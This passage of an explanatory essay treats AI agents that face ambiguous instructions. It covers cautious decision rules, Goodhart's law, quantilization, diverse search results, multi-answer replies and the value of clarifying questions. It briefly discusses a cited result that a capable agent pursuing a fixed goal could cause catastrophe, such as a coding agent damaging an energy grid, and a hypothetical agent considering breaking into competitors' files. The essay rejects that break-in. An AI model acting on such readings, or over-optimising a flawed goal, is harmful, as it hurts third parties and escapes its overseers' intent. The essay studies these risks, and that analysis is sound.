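A longer list of readings makes this worse. Suppose each reading has an independent 1% chance of making an action harmful. With 20 readings, there is an 82% chance that the action is harmless under all of them. With a thousand readings, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. An agent that found more readings would do less and less, even though the instruction hadn't changed.

One remedy is to judge actions against a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a worst-case rule needs one because rewards are relative and the zero on each goal's scale is arbitrary. If the agent sets one option to zero under every goal, it will always choose that option unless another is better under all of them. They tried several reference points, including the robot's starting state, which makes a very uncertain robot stay in place. The average of what the robot would have encountered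 in training performed best, and it keeps the robot close to behaviour the designer has already seen. For an office agent, the equivalent might be how the team has tidied its folders before.

Doing nothing is a sensible reference point for most office tasks, but it isn't always safe. If the folder holds customer data that the company must erase by midnight, leaving it alone is the harmful choice.

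Another remedy is to rule out an action if the readings under which it would do serious harm have a combined credence above some limit. This is better than ignoring every reading that is very unlikely on its own. In the competitor example, a thousand rare readings shared a credence of 20%, or 0.02% each, so an agent that dropped every reading below 0.1% would ignore a fifth of the total probability. A participant in an online debate suggested a rule based on combined credence, with a limit of 5%, but found it inelegant because both the limit and the definition of a bad outcome are arbitrary. The rule also treats a 4% chance of losing an afternoon's work and a 4% chance of losing the company's records alike, if both count as serious harm. The agent therefore still needs expected utility to choose among the actions that pass.

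Liampas got the best results from a different rule, which multiplies the variance of the possible rewards by a coefficient and subtracts the product from their average. For the shared folder, archiving has an average of 6.6 and a variance of about 20. With a coefficient of 1, the result is −13.4 and the agent does nothing. With a coefficient of 0.1, the result is 4.6 and the agent archives the reports. Unlike expected utility, this rule is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If every score in the table were ten times larger, the variance would be a hundred times larger, and the agent would do nothing even with the smaller coefficient. The rule also penalizes variance that comes from unexpectedly high rewards, and Liampas warns that a very high coefficient could lead an agent to prefer an action that is certain to be harmful to a useful one with an uncertain result.

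If the scores and credences are accurate, the agent doesn't need any of these rules, because expected utility already counts the losses. Extra caution makes sense when the agent may have underestimated a loss or overlooked a reading. That is a reason to apply the rules strictly to deletion, where the effects of either mistake are hard to undo, and more loosely to renaming files.

### Whether a mixture of readings survives strong optimisation

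Errors in the scores become more dangerous as an agent gets better at finding plans that score highly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the term *Goodhart's law* to cases in which people use a measure to optimise a system until further optimisation is useless or harmful. Armstrong had argued that an agent could avoid the problem by properly accounting for its uncertainty about the goal.

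Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that averaging over many possible goals makes optimisation safe. An average of slightly wrong goals is itself slightly wrong, so if optimising one such goal is dangerous, optimising the average is too. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to expect it to withstand an unlimited amount.

Having the right reading on the list doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect it. Suppose every reading scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the right one has a credence of 0.4. A plan that scores 0 under the right reading and 1 under all the others has an expected utility of 0.6, which beats a compromise that scores 0.55 under every reading. In general, the chosen plan could score 0 under any reading with a credence below one half. The more plans an agent can search through, the more likely it is to find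 one that does well under the other readings but fails under the right one.

Armstrong replied that this assumes the person's losses grow roughly in proportion to what they give up. If losing something essential is very bad, the average will reflect that. In the example, if the plan scored −5 instead of 0 under the right reading, its expected utility would be 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, and the compromise would score higher. Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed but preferred the assumption that plausible readings should have a great deal in common, because they all have to fit the same evidence. The readings of "clean up" differ on where the reports should go, but under all of them it would be bad to publish the reports or lock the team out of the folder. Demski was not sure that this overlap would be enough.

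Another participant argued that an agent can guard against every outcome the person would veto without having the right reading on its list, as long as each of those outcomes is unacceptable under at least one reading that is on the list. For example, an agent that hasn't thought of the auditors can still avoid moving the reports to offline storage if it has considered that a colleague might want to open them. This is much easier than guessing exactly what the person meant.

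An agent that averages across readings can still choose a plan that is very bad under one of them. If a plan gains 5 points under readings with a combined credence of 99%, a reading with a credence of 1% makes the average negative only if the loss under it exceeds 495 points. The participant wanted the agent to consult the person whenever a plan was very bad under a plausible reading. Demski answered that an agent can't spend unlimited resources on gathering information, and that it may eventually face readings it can't tell apart with any available evidence.

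Demski mentions one rule that would provide a real veto. The agent raises each reading's utility to the power of that reading's credence and multiplies the results, instead of averaging the utilities. If an action scores zero under any reading, the whole product is zero. The rule also removes the need for a common scale, because tripling the scores under one reading multiplies every action's product by the same amount. But the result depends heavily on where each reading's zero is set. If each reading's worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1, archiving the reports gets about 0.92, while tidying and deleting both get 0. The veto is right for deletion, but tidying gets a zero only because it is the least useful of the three actions for someone who wanted the reports gone, which doesn't justify a veto. With thousands of readings, this rule would block nearly everything, just as the worst-case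 rule does, so an agent should reserve the veto for serious harm.

An agent can correct some errors by keeping records of how its plans turn out. If plans with a predicted score above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, the agent can lower such predictions in future. But records help little with a kind of plan that nobody has tried, and a strong optimiser tends to find those plans. The *AISC team report* (2023), by researchers at AI Safety Camp, accepts that an agent with ideal beliefs would avoid Goodhart's law as far as possible. The researchers doubt that a real agent could have such beliefs, because good priors are hard to specify, the best-scoring actions usually lie far from the data, and exact calculation may take too long.

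Demski is more hopeful about *quantilization*, which limits how hard the agent optimises. The agent starts with a set of ordinary plans and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as in the original set, so a bizarre plan that would come up once in a million draws now comes up at most ten times in a million. When the scores are right, choosing at random can't beat taking the best action, but it gives some protection against a plan that scores highly by mistake. How much protection it gives depends on how good the original set of plans is.

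A more recent mathematical result supports limiting optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed goal defined purely by outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe. To prevent this through the goal alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid as it was, and one that acts randomly would struggle to get a single change accepted. A superintelligent agent that maximises a score based on outages and test results could do far more damage.

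An average over readings is also a fixed goal once the agent stops learning about the person, so the argument applies to it if the other conditions hold. The argument doesn't show that averaging is dangerous for an agent choosing among three ordinary ways to clean up a folder. Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right limit on an agent's capabilities both avoids catastrophe and leads to valuable outcomes. In practice, an office agent should be suspicious of a plan that scores far above anything a competent colleague would have done with the same instruction.

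### Shares for harmful readings

Dividing effort in proportion to credence creates a different risk, because even an unlikely reading gets some of the effort. The 2022 proposal concedes that some might go to hellish readings, and says this makes extreme suffering more likely than it would be with an AI whose goal was unrelated to human wishes.

Averaging offers more protection here than a proportional split, under which nothing weighs against suffering. As a participant in the debate with Demski pointed out, if an AI gives reasonable credence to a goal that heavily penalises suffering, a world with suffering in it will score worse than the same world without it. The suffering would remain only if other readings favoured it by enough to make up the difference.

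The same problem can arise in an office. Suppose the agent with ten hours to find out how the competitors are doing assigns a credence of 1% to the reading that it should break into their internal files. A proportional split would give this reading six minutes, which might be long enough to succeed. Spending only a hundredth of its time on a break-in doesn't reduce the damage to a hundredth. So before starting work on any share, the agent should score that work under all the other readings and drop it if the average is worse than doing nothing. Even if the person did mean a break-in, the agent should refuse, because the harm would fall on the competitors.

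## Serving several readings with one piece of work

An agent that divides ten hours between finances and products does two separate jobs, but sometimes one piece of work can be useful whichever reading is right. For the question about film rentals, for example, the agent can give both averages, $2.00 and $1.50 a day, in one line. Search engines, which often have to fill a page of results from a word or two, have faced this problem for much longer than agents have.

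### How a search engine can fill a page

*Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of the query "Flash", which could refer to Adobe's Flash player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a British village. If 60% of people who type it want something about technology, a proportional rule would give technology six of the ten results. But someone looking for the player will probably be happy with Adobe's official site, so the other five technology results add little.

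Agrawal and colleagues instead maximise the chance that a user finds at least one useful page:

chance of success = Σ credence(reading) × (1 − chance that every listed page fails under that reading)

They assume that pages on the same reading succeed or fail independently, so the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. Their greedy algorithm fills one place at a time. It gives each reading a weight, which starts as the reading's credence. To score a page, it multiplies the weight of each reading the page serves by the page's chance of satisfying the user on that reading, then adds up the results. It picks the page with the highest score and multiplies the weight of each reading that page serves by the chance that the page fails on that reading.

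In one worked example, reading 1 has a probability of 0.7 and reading 2 has a probability of 0.3. The three best pages for reading 1 have a 50%, 20% and 15% chance of satisfying someone who meant it, and four more have a 5% chance each. Reading 2 has three pages, each with a 33% chance.

| Place | Gain from the best page left for reading 1 | Gain from the best page left for reading 2 | Page chosen | Chance of success so far |
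|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.350 | 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.099 | Reading 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.070 | 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.099 | Reading 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.070 | 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.066 | Reading 1 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.042 | 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.066 | Reading 2 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.042 | 0.13 × 0.33 = 0.044 | Reading 2 | 63% |

The algorithm gives three of the five places to reading 2, the less likely one, because reading 1 runs out of good pages. Using all five places for reading 1 would succeed only 49% of the time. Giving three places to reading 1 and two to reading 2 would do almost as well as the algorithm's split, so leaving out a reading lowers the success rate far more here than getting the split slightly wrong.

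The algorithm always finds the best list if each page serves only one reading, but it may not when pages serve several, as with the overlapping drafts about competitors.

The shortfall is limited because each new page adds less as the list grows. Adding all five pages from the best possible list would close the gap in value between the current list and that one. Their separate gains add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them would close a fifth or more of it alone. The algorithm always picks a page at least as good as that one, so each step leaves at most 80% of the remaining gap. After five steps, at most 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original gap remains, so the list achieves at least 67% of the best possible value. With more places on the list, the guarantee falls towards the 63% that also applies to portfolios of drafts.

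Agrawal and colleagues used the algorithm to reorder one search engine's top 50 results for about 900 queries. The new order scored higher than three commercial engines, but the researchers had chosen and scored the pages using the same estimates of what people wanted. They then paid online workers to pick the most likely meaning of each of 200 queries and rate the results. The new order still scored higher, 0.869 to 0.860 over the first five results, out of a maximum of 1.

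Sakai writes in *Challenges in Diversity Evaluation* that a varied page of results is probably sensible when the search engine knows nothing about the user. An agent usually knows more about its user, and its results take longer to read than a line on a search page.

### Several answers in one reply

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that over half of a sample of Google queries were ambiguous, often in ways that only became clear after some research. For example, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 if the premiere counts and on 16 November if it doesn't. The task for systems was to list every plausible answer and reword the question to fit each one. On questions with several answers, the paper's best system found only 25% of them.

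A bare list of answers can leave the reader wondering why there is more than one. A list of France's rulers in 1830, for instance, wouldn't explain that there were two because of a revolution. For *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) therefore had trained annotators write paragraphs, averaging about 65 words, to answer 6,316 ambiguous questions. A good paragraph had to include every valid answer, explain how the answers relate, read fluently and rest on a source. The researchers dropped questions with more than six readings, including one with 46, because they doubted that a coherent paragraph could cover them all.

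Saparina and Lapata prefer a numbered list that pairs each reading with its answer, so that people can find theirs quickly. Separate answers are sometimes unavoidable. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs its own database query. After training, their small model gave every valid query for 74% of ambiguous requests like this, up from 4%. A model almost sixty times larger did so for 18% with the same prompt.

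The trained model also gave unnecessary answers. On clear questions about a passage of text, it included the right answer 91% of the time, but only 41% of the answers it listed were right. In one response to a database request, four of its interpretations were the same query with different syntax. The reader then has to find the useful answer among repeats and irrelevant alternatives. An agent can remove some repeats by running the queries and merging those with identical results. Even a list without repeats may look more complete than it is, because a model leaves out readings it has no information about, as in the *Jungle Book* example from Tang and colleagues.

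### Several answers compared with one question

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on both long replies and questions:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Suppose accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, each extra answer takes 40 words, and each word subtracts half a point. Adding an answer for a reading with a credence of 0.3 gains up to 30 points and loses 20, so it is worthwhile. Adding one for a reading with a credence of 0.1 gains at most 10 points and also loses 20, so it isn't. The penalty per word depends on the setting, and is higher for someone listening to the reply while driving than for someone at a desk.

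Berant and colleagues tested fixed strategies on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, while another copy of the model played the user. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the model scored 52 for accuracy when it answered directly, 55 when it gave several answers, and 63 when it asked one question first. On general-knowledge questions, all three strategies scored between 14 and 16, perhaps because the model often didn't know the answer under any reading.

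Saparina and Lapata got the opposite result. Their trained model's lists covered every valid answer for 74% of database requests and 61% of questions about a passage. When the same model asked an open question first and a larger model simulated the user's possible replies, the figures were 63% and 55%. Some of the open questions were about the wrong ambiguity, and the larger model sometimes left out plausible replies.

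The studies disagree partly because their models were trained differently. Saparina and Lapata trained their model to list readings but not to ask about them, while the fixed strategies in the other study used a model with no special training in either. Neither study measured how long real people took to find their answer in a list, and that time is the main drawback of listing.

With penalties subtracted, giving several answers scored much lower than answering directly in the financial test, at −21 compared with 42. However, these averages include conversations with a penalty of 5 points per word, in which even a perfect 20-word answer scored zero. More worryingly, a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, hardly adjusted to the penalty. On general-knowledge questions, it gave several answers 67% of the time when the penalty was 0.1 points per word and 58% of the time when it was 5.

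### Acting on a stated assumption

A shorter reply covers one reading and states the assumption behind it. Suppose the agent archives the old reports and tells the person that it took "clean up" to mean "archive". Archiving has an expected utility of 6.6, none of which comes from the tidying reading. But if someone who wanted tidying reads the note and asks for a correction, they may still get a result worth 7 instead of 10. That adds 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 to the expected utility if everyone who wanted tidying reads the note, and about 1 if half of them do.

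*A Reliability Test for Ambiguous Instructions* accepts this approach for reversible tasks with minor consequences, such as shortening a paragraph when the user gives no target length. It would not accept the approach for "Review this application and tell me whether it qualifies" if the agent doesn't know which programme or jurisdiction applies. A fluent verdict could hide the missing information, and someone might lose a benefit before anyone noticed.

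In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how often models assume the wrong thing. They gave a simulated user one reading of each ambiguous question, and the simulated user corrected any answer that didn't fit that reading. With no special guidance, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered straight away. Only about 31% of their conversations on general-knowledge questions contained neither a wrong assumption nor a needless question.

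That figure sounds worse than it is. The researchers tested every reading of each question equally often, and the questions averaged 3.2 readings, so a model that guessed once per question could have matched the user only about 31% of the time. In ordinary use, the most common reading would be right more often.

Dutta and colleagues describe a "default entity trap", in which a model picks the best-known possibility, such as the American version over the British one or a film over a radio programme. When asked for charts, models guessed which data belonged on which axis. Asking an agent to state its assumptions won't catch all of these errors, because it can't disclose an assumption it doesn't realise it is making.

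The simulated user always pointed out wrong assumptions, but real people may not notice them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions and made some of its responses break explicit requirements. When the assistant asked clarifying questions first, people felt better understood, but they spent less time checking its responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error close to what the assistant had asked about.

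A note that shows care over one detail might also make people check the rest less closely, although Zheng and colleagues didn't test stated assumptions. The agent should therefore put the assumption at the top and say what depends on it. "I counted reports from before 2024 as old and archived 30 files" is easier to check than a general remark that it used its judgement.

### Shared steps, drafts and reversible changes

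Some steps are useful under every reading. Whether the person wants the old reports archived, tidied or deleted, the agent has to find them and check whether anyone still uses them. It can score each step by adding up the probabilities it assigns to the readings under which that step helps. Finding the reports scores 1 because it helps under every reading, while deleting them scores 0.1 if the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the person wants them deleted. The agent can start with the shared steps and stop to reconsider when the next step would do harm under a plausible reading.

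This work may also resolve the ambiguity. In the database study by Xu and colleagues, running both queries would usually have shown that the choice didn't matter. But the readings eventually require different steps, and listing thirty old reports doesn't clean the folder. Some shared steps also commit the agent more than they appear to. For example, giving every report a consistent name may break links that colleagues rely on.

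The agent can also prepare a draft, such as a list of proposed file moves, an unsent email or a code change in a separate copy of the project. A draft gives the person something concrete to react to. In a study of 75 conversations, *DiscoverLLM* (2026) found that people actually reversed an earlier preference in only four. Some apparent reversals were people switching between directions the model had offered. If people usually refine what they want rather than reverse it, much of an early draft should remain useful.

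Drafts leave some of the work to the person, and the folder stays messy until they review them. A reversible change avoids this delay because the job is done unless someone objects. The agent needs to record the original names and locations. It should also check that the effects are reversible, since moving a file back on Tuesday doesn't help a colleague who needed it on Monday.

A draft that compromises between several readings can fail to satisfy any of them. If a manager may want either a one-page briefing on the competitors or a forty-page reference document, a fifteen-page report is too long for a briefing and not detailed enough for a reference. The agent can miss this problem if it checks only that the report contains something for each reading. It should ask whether someone who meant that reading would accept the result as finished. Here, the full document with a one-page summary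 at the front would pass under both readings.

### Parallel attempts

Coding agents can also make several complete attempts at a task. OpenAI's Codex can do this to let users "pick the best approach", according to the announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026) describes a setting for one to four attempts, where the user compares the results by hand.

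Extra attempts help only if someone or something can pick out a good one. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), two small models each made 16 attempts at each of 500 real software problems. An attempt chosen at random solved the problem 22.6% of the time for one model and 39.6% for the other. Always choosing a correct attempt when one existed would have raised these figures to 51.4% and 65.6%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that figures for perfect choice show only whether a correct attempt exists, because they depend on hidden tests the agent can't use.

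Automatic selection can come close to that limit. *SWE-Master* (2026) simulated the results of running tests on each attempt and solved nearly as many problems as a perfect selector would have. But selection often makes no difference. On roughly half the problems in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026), all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed, so most of the extra computation on those problems was wasted.

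These experiments used problems with a defined right answer. With an ambiguous instruction, a test can show that an attempt works but not that it does what the person meant. If someone asks for a faster report page, one attempt might make the page load sooner and another might shorten the report. Both could pass every test, so the person would still have to choose.

Independent attempts also tend to follow the same reading. When Saparina and Lapata drew ten separate responses from their model before training, the set never covered every reading of an ambiguous database request. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* suggests using different models for variety, but those models may share a default reading. As with drafts, giving each attempt its own reading is more reliable.

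The person then needs an easy way to compare the results. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, a design guide for AI products, recommends putting the most probable option first when there are many, letting people ask for others, and avoiding options that are irrelevant or too similar. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 computer science students helped a system work out which program they wanted. They answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than questions about a program's inputs and outputs, in about the same time. For the report page, the agent could label the options "loads sooner" and "shorter report" instead of showing two sets of code changes.

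Comparing alternatives only where it matters can save computation. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a preliminary study in which a coding agent compared several possible next actions before continuing. When the agent did this at every step, it used 2.32 times as much computation as normal and solved 76.0% of the problems. When it did this at only 4% of steps, it used 1.29 times as much and solved 76.6%.

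An agent with an ambiguous instruction can save effort by doing the shared steps once and splitting the work only where the readings diverge. If a task takes ten steps and the first six are the same under two readings, two complete attempts take twenty steps, while splitting after the sixth takes fourteen. Each branch needs its own copy of the files, and splitting doesn't work for actions such as sending an email, which the agent can't try in two versions.

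## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

If the agent archives the old reports without asking, its expected utility is 6.6. If it knew what the person meant, it could achieve a utility of 10 under every reading. A clarifying question is worth asking if the answer is likely to raise the agent's expected utility enough to justify the person's trouble in answering.

The *value of information* measures how much of the gap a question should close:

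value(question) = Σ chance of answer × expected utility of the best action after that answer − expected utility of the best action now

The idea goes back at least to the early 1930s. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) developed methods for weighing the benefits of collecting data against the expense. In 1966 Ronald Howard asked how much a construction company should pay a spy to learn its rivals' lowest bid for a contract. The most it should pay is the profit it expects with the information minus the profit it expects without it.

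An agent can use the same calculation to decide which question to ask. For each possible question, it subtracts the cost from the value, and it asks the one with the largest positive result. After getting an answer, it updates its credences and calculates again. When no remaining question is worth more than it costs, the agent acts.

### Five questions about the shared folder

Suppose the agent asks, "Do you want the names and formatting tidied?" If the person says yes, which has a 30% chance, the agent tidies the reports and scores 10. If the person says no, the credence in archiving rises to 0.86 and in deletion to 0.14, and archiving then has an expected utility of 9.43. The expected utility of asking is therefore 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9.43 = 9.6, so the question is worth 9.6 − 6.6 = 3.0. The table compares it with four others.

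| Question | What the agent does next | Expected utility after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I archive, tidy or delete them?" | Whatever the person chooses | 10 | 3.4 |
| "Do you want the names and formatting tidied?" | Yes: tidy. No: archive | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| "Do you want them moved to the archive?" | Yes: archive. No: tidy | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| "Should I delete them?" | Yes: delete. No: archive | 7.0 | 0.4 |
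| "Are you short of storage space?" | Archive either way | 6.6 | 0 |

Asking whether to delete the reports would help little, because archiving them is already a fair fallback for someone who wanted them gone. There is only a 10% chance that the user would say yes, and a yes would raise the score from 6 to 10.

The question about storage space can change the agent's credences but not its action. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the person answers yes. A yes would raise the agent's credence in deletion from 0.1 to 0.25, and a no would lower it to 0.05. Archiving is the best action either way, so asking would interrupt the person without improving the agent's choice.

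A more informative question can also be worth less than a less informative one. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the result of a fair coin flip. Asking about archiving provides 0.97 bits and asking about tidying only 0.88, because an answer with 60–40 odds is harder to predict than one with 30–70 odds. But asking about tidying is worth more, because after a no the agent can archive the reports, which suits both remaining readings fairly well. After a no to archiving, the agent has to choose between tidying and deleting, and tidying does nothing for someone who wanted the reports deleted.

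If 10 points stand for an hour of the person's time, the three-way question is worth about 20 minutes, the tidying question 18 minutes and the deletion question less than two and a half. If reading and answering any of them takes three minutes, or half a point, the agent should ask the three-way question, for a net gain of 2.9 points. If it asks about tidying first and the person says no, a second question, "Archive or delete?", would add 0.57 points, barely more than the half point of time it takes. Offering all three options at once is better because the person has to answer only once.

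### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities while working on a task. The model first gives a probability to each thing the user may want or, in a medical task, to each condition a patient may have. It then proposes a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes and no. For each question, the model predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, which gives the overall chance of each answer. It then estimates the probabilities of the possibilities again with each hypothetical answer added to the conversation. The agent calculates the question's value from the expected utility of the best action after each answer. If the best question's value exceeds its cost, the agent asks it, adds the real answer to the conversation and repeats the process.

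They tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a version of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals. In the medical task, it chose among 15 conditions using real conversations between doctors and patients. For flights, it saw a traveller's choices in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights they would prefer. For shopping, the researchers removed details from requests, so a request for a medium red Adidas T-shirt might become "buy a t-shirt".

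The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop asking, or ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers report that their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1, for example, the method scored as well on flights as always asking four questions, but asked an average of 1.5.

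One experiment varied the penalty Gemini 2.5 Flash received for asking a question. Each score combines results from ten animal games and one diagnosis, so an agent that was always right and asked no questions would score 20.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence threshold) |
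| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The method's largest lead over the alternatives was 1.36 points, at a question cost of 0.05. The comparison favored the alternatives, because the researchers picked the alternatives' best setting for each cost after seeing the results. But at the highest cost, the method did worse than asking nothing. With accurate estimates, this would not happen on average, because the agent would skip questions that weren't worth asking.

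The new method also had some smaller shortfalls. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 in the combined game, while using every permitted question scored 14.40. In the shopping task with a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52, while buying something immediately scored 0.54.

The estimates appear too high in at least some cases. If 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no question can raise the chance of a correct guess only from 1% to 2%, which is worth 0.01 points. Yet in the worked example, the model estimated the value at 0.26 near the start of the game. GPT-4.1 also asked almost as many questions about each animal when the penalty per question was 0.05 (11.5) as when it was 0.01 (11.8).

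The overestimates may have helped, because the method looks only one question ahead. With exact probabilities and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it would stop before asking anything. But seven good questions are enough to identify any of the 100 animals, which would earn 1 point for a total penalty of 0.35. A better method would evaluate a whole series of questions before deciding whether to ask the first.

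The method also depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues found that these were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. Their approach does its calculations during the task, while other approaches, such as the one in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), train a model to ask clarifying questions.

### Confidence thresholds and robots that ask for help

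The simpler rule of asking whenever confidence is below some threshold, such as 90%, ignores the stakes. For the earlier agent with a credence of 0.97 in deletion and 0.03 in archiving, deleting without asking has an expected utility of 6.7, and a question that settles the matter raises this to 10. The question is worth 3.3, nearly as much as when the agent was only 60% sure of the most likely reading, but an agent following the 90% rule would delete the files without asking.

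Dong and colleagues give examples in which a fixed confidence threshold would make an agent ask too many questions or too few. In one animal guessing game, their method stopped after eight questions, when the agent was 55% confident and another question would have been worth only 0.05 points. It correctly guessed an alpaca. With a 90% threshold, the agent would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In a medical case where a correct diagnosis earned 10 points, the agent was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. That diagnosis was wrong, but a 90% threshold would have stopped the agent there. The new method put the value of continuing at 0.70 and asked several more questions, after which the agent's best guess had changed to constipation.

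Someone still has to decide how many minutes of the user's time to count for a question, just as someone has to set a threshold. But a number of minutes has a meaning outside the calculation, and it can stay the same when the stakes change.

Zhang and Choi use a fixed budget instead. If an assistant may ask about 20% of requests, it ranks them by how much it expects an answer to help and asks about the top fifth. This is useful for comparing systems, because each one interrupts people equally often. But an agent working on one folder has no set of requests to rank. A fixed budget could also lead it to ask unnecessary questions on an easy day and too few on a difficult one.

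KnowNo, one of the methods Ivanova and colleagues tested on kitchen instructions, sets a target success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Robots That Ask For Help* with the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter.

A language model writes four possible plans, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, as in a multiple-choice test. To decide which options count as plausible, the researchers label the right option in about 400 example situations. For a target success rate of 85%, they find a cutoff score that the right option passes in slightly more than 85% of them. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. If only one is left, it acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

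This technique, *conformal prediction*, provides a statistical guarantee even if the model's scores are inaccurate. When the robot used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, its plans still met the target, but it had to ask more often. The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the examples and that the person always gives the right answer.

In one kitchen test with a newer model, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. With a simpler way of choosing the plausible options, it had the same success rate but asked for help in 81% of trials. A robot that never asked chose the right plan in 62%.

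KnowNo controls how often the robot is wrong, but not how much damage its mistakes do. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as moving a block to the wrong side of a table. So an agent that is 97% sure the person wants the reports deleted may have only one option above the cutoff, and would then delete them without asking.

### When a free answer can do harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers expected utility, which might suggest that an agent should always want a free answer. Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931. As Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent that asks first can choose its action based on the answer, while an agent that acts now has to choose one action to cover every possible answer.

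If the agent asks about tidying but archives the reports whatever the answer, its expected utility is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 9.43 = 6.6, the same as if it had never asked. If it switches to tidying after a yes, the first term rises from 0 to 3. Asking can't lower its expected utility below 6.6, because it could always ignore the answer.

The proof assumes that asking doesn't change what the actions are worth. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, someone would rather read a crime novel than a biography because they enjoy the suspense. Finding out who the villain is would spoil the novel, so they would read the biography instead. Similarly, an agent planning a surprise party would spoil the surprise by asking the guest of honour which restaurant they would like.

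In another counterexample, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person will choose unaided and puts a dollar in it. If the prediction is accurate, the person can expect to win $1 by following their first impulse. Reading a note that names the right box with 90% reliability lowers this to $0.90. The note is informative, but the person's first impulse was already a better guide to the right box.

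The agent also has to make good use of the answer. Zhang and Choi gave older language models ambiguous sentences to translate, along with answers to clarifying questions about them. GPT-3 preferred the intended translation 86% of the time, up from 50% without the answers, but a small Llama 2 model dropped from 50% to 43%.

An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility may have a reason to refuse a free answer. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele show that Good's result doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, such as someone who can only say that a probability is between 0.2 and 0.6.

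The same can happen with the cautious rule that Liampas used for robots, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. Suppose leaving a folder alone always scores 4, while cleaning it up is equally likely to score 5 or 15. Cleaning then has an average of 10 and a variance of 25. With a coefficient of 0.3, its value under the rule is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the agent leaves the folder alone. If the agent first found out which score it would get, there would be no variance, and it would clean the folder in either case. But before the agent asks, "ask, then clean" is also worth only 2.5 under the rule, less than the 4 for leaving the folder alone. The agent would therefore choose not to ask, even if asking took no time or effort, to avoid cleaning the folder, which is certain to score higher than leaving it alone.

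An agent may also be unsure what is valuable, or how to make decisions at all. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, imagines that Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or bet it on a coin flip to win a mug worth 96. Under expected utility theory, the bet is worth 48, so she should take it. Under a risk-averse theory that squares the chance of winning, the bet is worth only 24, so she should keep the sticker. Rita thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct, and an oracle offers to tell her which one is.

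| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average of the two | Average, counting each theory only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

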